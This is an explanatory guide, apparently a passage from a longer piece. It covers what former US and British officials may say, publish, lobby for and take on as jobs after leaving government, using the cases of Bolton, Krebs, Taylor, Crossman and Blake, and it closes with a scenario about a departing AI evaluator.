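A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts whom former executive branch officials may try to influence on someone else's behalf. It does not stop them from taking a job or criticizing a policy in public.

| Who it covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, such as a contract | Trying to influence the executive branch or a court on that matter for someone else | For life |
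| Anyone who had such a matter under their official responsibility in their last year | The same | Two years |
| Senior officials | Trying to influence their old agency for someone else, on any matter on which they seek official action | One year |
| The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | The same, extended to top officials across the executive branch | Two years |

An agreement to test one company's model is probably a matter involving specific parties, while a general policy, such as whether to regulate advanced AI, is not. A former evaluator at the government's testing center could therefore, on behalf of an advocacy group, urge the center to publish more evaluations, unless they had held a senior post within the past year. They could not urge it to reopen the evaluation they had worked on if they were acting on the group's behalf. The law exempts communications that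 only supply scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. An evaluator who discovers an error in an old test should ask the center's ethics office about that exemption before contacting anyone else.

These lobbying limits do not generally apply to contacts with Congress, though senior officials face extra restrictions on representing foreign governments.

### Penalties after leaving

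Former officials have no government job to lose, but those who become consultants or contractors often need a security clearance to work. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In the order, he accused the signers of using the standing of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. They had submitted the letter to the CIA's review board before publishing it, which protected them from being accused of revealing secrets, but they still lost their clearances over what they said.

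On April 9 Trump signed memoranda about two more former appointees (Price, 2025, *Trump signs orders targeting ‘Anonymous’ author and former top cybersecurity official*). One was Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. Trump accused him of suppressing conservative views and of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the election was rigged (White House, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*). Courts and audits had found no fraud that could have changed the result. Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered a review of his government service.

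Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote an anonymous newspaper article in 2018 about resistance to Trump inside the administration, and later a book. In the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (2025), Trump declared that Taylor had illegally published classified conversations and that such conduct could be treasonous. In the same memorandum, he ordered the department to look for evidence that Taylor had disclosed classified information, so he had announced a conclusion before the review began.

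Both memoranda also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with the two men, pending review. They named SentinelOne, the security company that employed Krebs, and the University of Pennsylvania in Taylor's case. An AI safety group that does classified work might hesitate to hire an outspoken former official if its other staff could lose their clearances too. *Former Trump official targeted with government probe vows to fight*, by Dawsey and Volz, reported that Krebs decided to leave SentinelOne to contest the order more freely. Taylor asked independent government watchdogs to investigate the order against him, Fortune (2025) reported. No charges against either man appear to be public.

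### The prosecution of John Bolton

Bolton submitted his memoir for prepublication review in December 2019. By April 2020 the career official reviewing it had no more changes to request, but the White House had a political appointee review it again and withheld written clearance. Bolton published the book in June 2020 without clearance. A judge refused to stop it because copies had already gone out across the country, but warned that Bolton had risked losing his profits and being prosecuted. The Justice Department under President Biden dropped its lawsuit against him in 2021.

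In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bolton in a later criminal case over his private notes, on 18 counts of transmitting and retaining national defense information. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, he had put top secret material into diary entries and sent them to two relatives through personal accounts. The material included foreign military plans and intelligence from human sources. After he left office, a hacker believed to have links to Iran broke into one of the accounts. Bolton reported the hack but did not mention the top secret material.

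Bolton pleaded guilty to one count in June 2026, and on December 4 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced him to six months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for five years and his lawyer for probation, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). He must report to prison on February 8, 2027, and the conviction also costs him his federal pension. He agreed to pay $2.25 million, which the Washington Examiner's *John Bolton pleads guilty to one count of mishandling classified information* (2026) describes as nearly equal to the sales of his memoir. The payment is therefore about as much as the government could have hoped to win in the lawsuit it had abandoned.

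After the indictment, Bolton called it part of Trump's retribution against him. The administration denies that politics drives such cases, and ABC News' *Here's a list of the individuals, including James Comey* reports that career prosecutors investigated this one and that the investigation began before Trump returned to office. Bolton also admitted the offense, which makes his case weaker evidence of retaliation than the memoranda about Krebs and Taylor. His case is a warning to officials who keep diaries for future books, because keeping notes about secret work can be a crime even if they never publish them.

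### Britain's duty of confidence

The Civil Service Code forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Former officials also remain subject to the Official Secrets Act for what they learned in government. They are otherwise free to oppose the government, because the Code requires impartiality only while they serve.

British officials may not publish memoirs of government while they are employed. They need permission from the head of their department and the head of the civil service before they agree to publish a memoir after leaving. British reviewers can object to more than American ones can. Besides secrets, they look for damage to foreign relations and to the trust between ministers and officials, so they could object to an account of a minister ignoring advice on AI even if nothing in it were classified. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, a former ambassador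 to the United Nations, shelved a book on the Iraq war in 2005 after the foreign secretary objected. It came out in 2016.

If an author refuses to make changes, the government has to persuade a court to enforce the duty of confidence. Judges then weigh the harm of publishing against the public interest in it, which they do not do in prosecutions under the Official Secrets Act. In 1975 the government tried to stop publication of the diaries of Richard Crossman, a former cabinet minister. The judge accepted that cabinet discussions could be confidential, but allowed publication because the discussions in the diaries were about ten years old.

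Former officials can also lose the money they earn from a book, as Snepp did. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison and published an autobiography in 1990. Its contents were no longer secret, but Blake had promised never to disclose official information. In 2000 the House of Lords awarded the government the roughly £90,000 that the publisher still owed him. The judges treated this as an exceptional remedy, so an ordinary official who wrote about AI policy would be less likely to face it.

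### Britain's business appointment rules

For up to two years after they leave government, British officials may need approval to take a new job. The rules are meant to stop officials from favoring a future employer while in government, or bringing it inside knowledge and contacts afterwards. A department can impose a waiting period, forbid the person to lobby the government for the new employer, or bar them from working on particular subjects. Officials below the senior civil service need to apply only if the job raises a specific concern, such as recent official dealings with the employer.

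The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the most senior cases but could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving the most senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving ministers. Departments still decide most other cases.

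### An article, a briefing and a new job

Suppose a tester who was not a senior official leaves a government AI center and wants to write an article calling for AI evaluations to be published, brief a legislator, and join an AI safety group.

| Plan | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Write an article using public information | Free, unless a secrecy agreement covers the subject; then submit it first | Free |
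| Describe an unpublished test in the article | Barred if classified; needs the developer's consent if the result is confidential to it; otherwise probably free | Needs the old department's permission |
| Tell a legislator that the policy is dangerous | Free | Free |
| Give the legislator a classified result | Barred outside authorized channels | Barred without authorization |
| Join the safety group | Free | May need approval for up to two years |
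| Lobby the old center for the group about a model the tester evaluated | Barred for life on that matter, with an exception for purely technical information | The department can forbid it for up to two years |

An American tester who signed the agreement for sensitive compartmented information should allow at least six weeks for review of an article, since it can take longer than the promised 30 working days. Notes for a legislator may also need review if they touch on the same subject. The legal right to inform Congress covers employees, so the tester has to rely on the First Amendment after resigning.

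Leaving government may help a tester most when the tests are unclassified and anyone can download the model. The June 2026 halt on publishing evaluations does not stop an outside safety group from running its own tests. The tester could join the group, design a new experiment using public methods, and publish the result without revealing anything from the government job. If the model is available only inside government, the tester cannot repeat the work outside, and someone authorized to share the evidence must deliver it to legislators.
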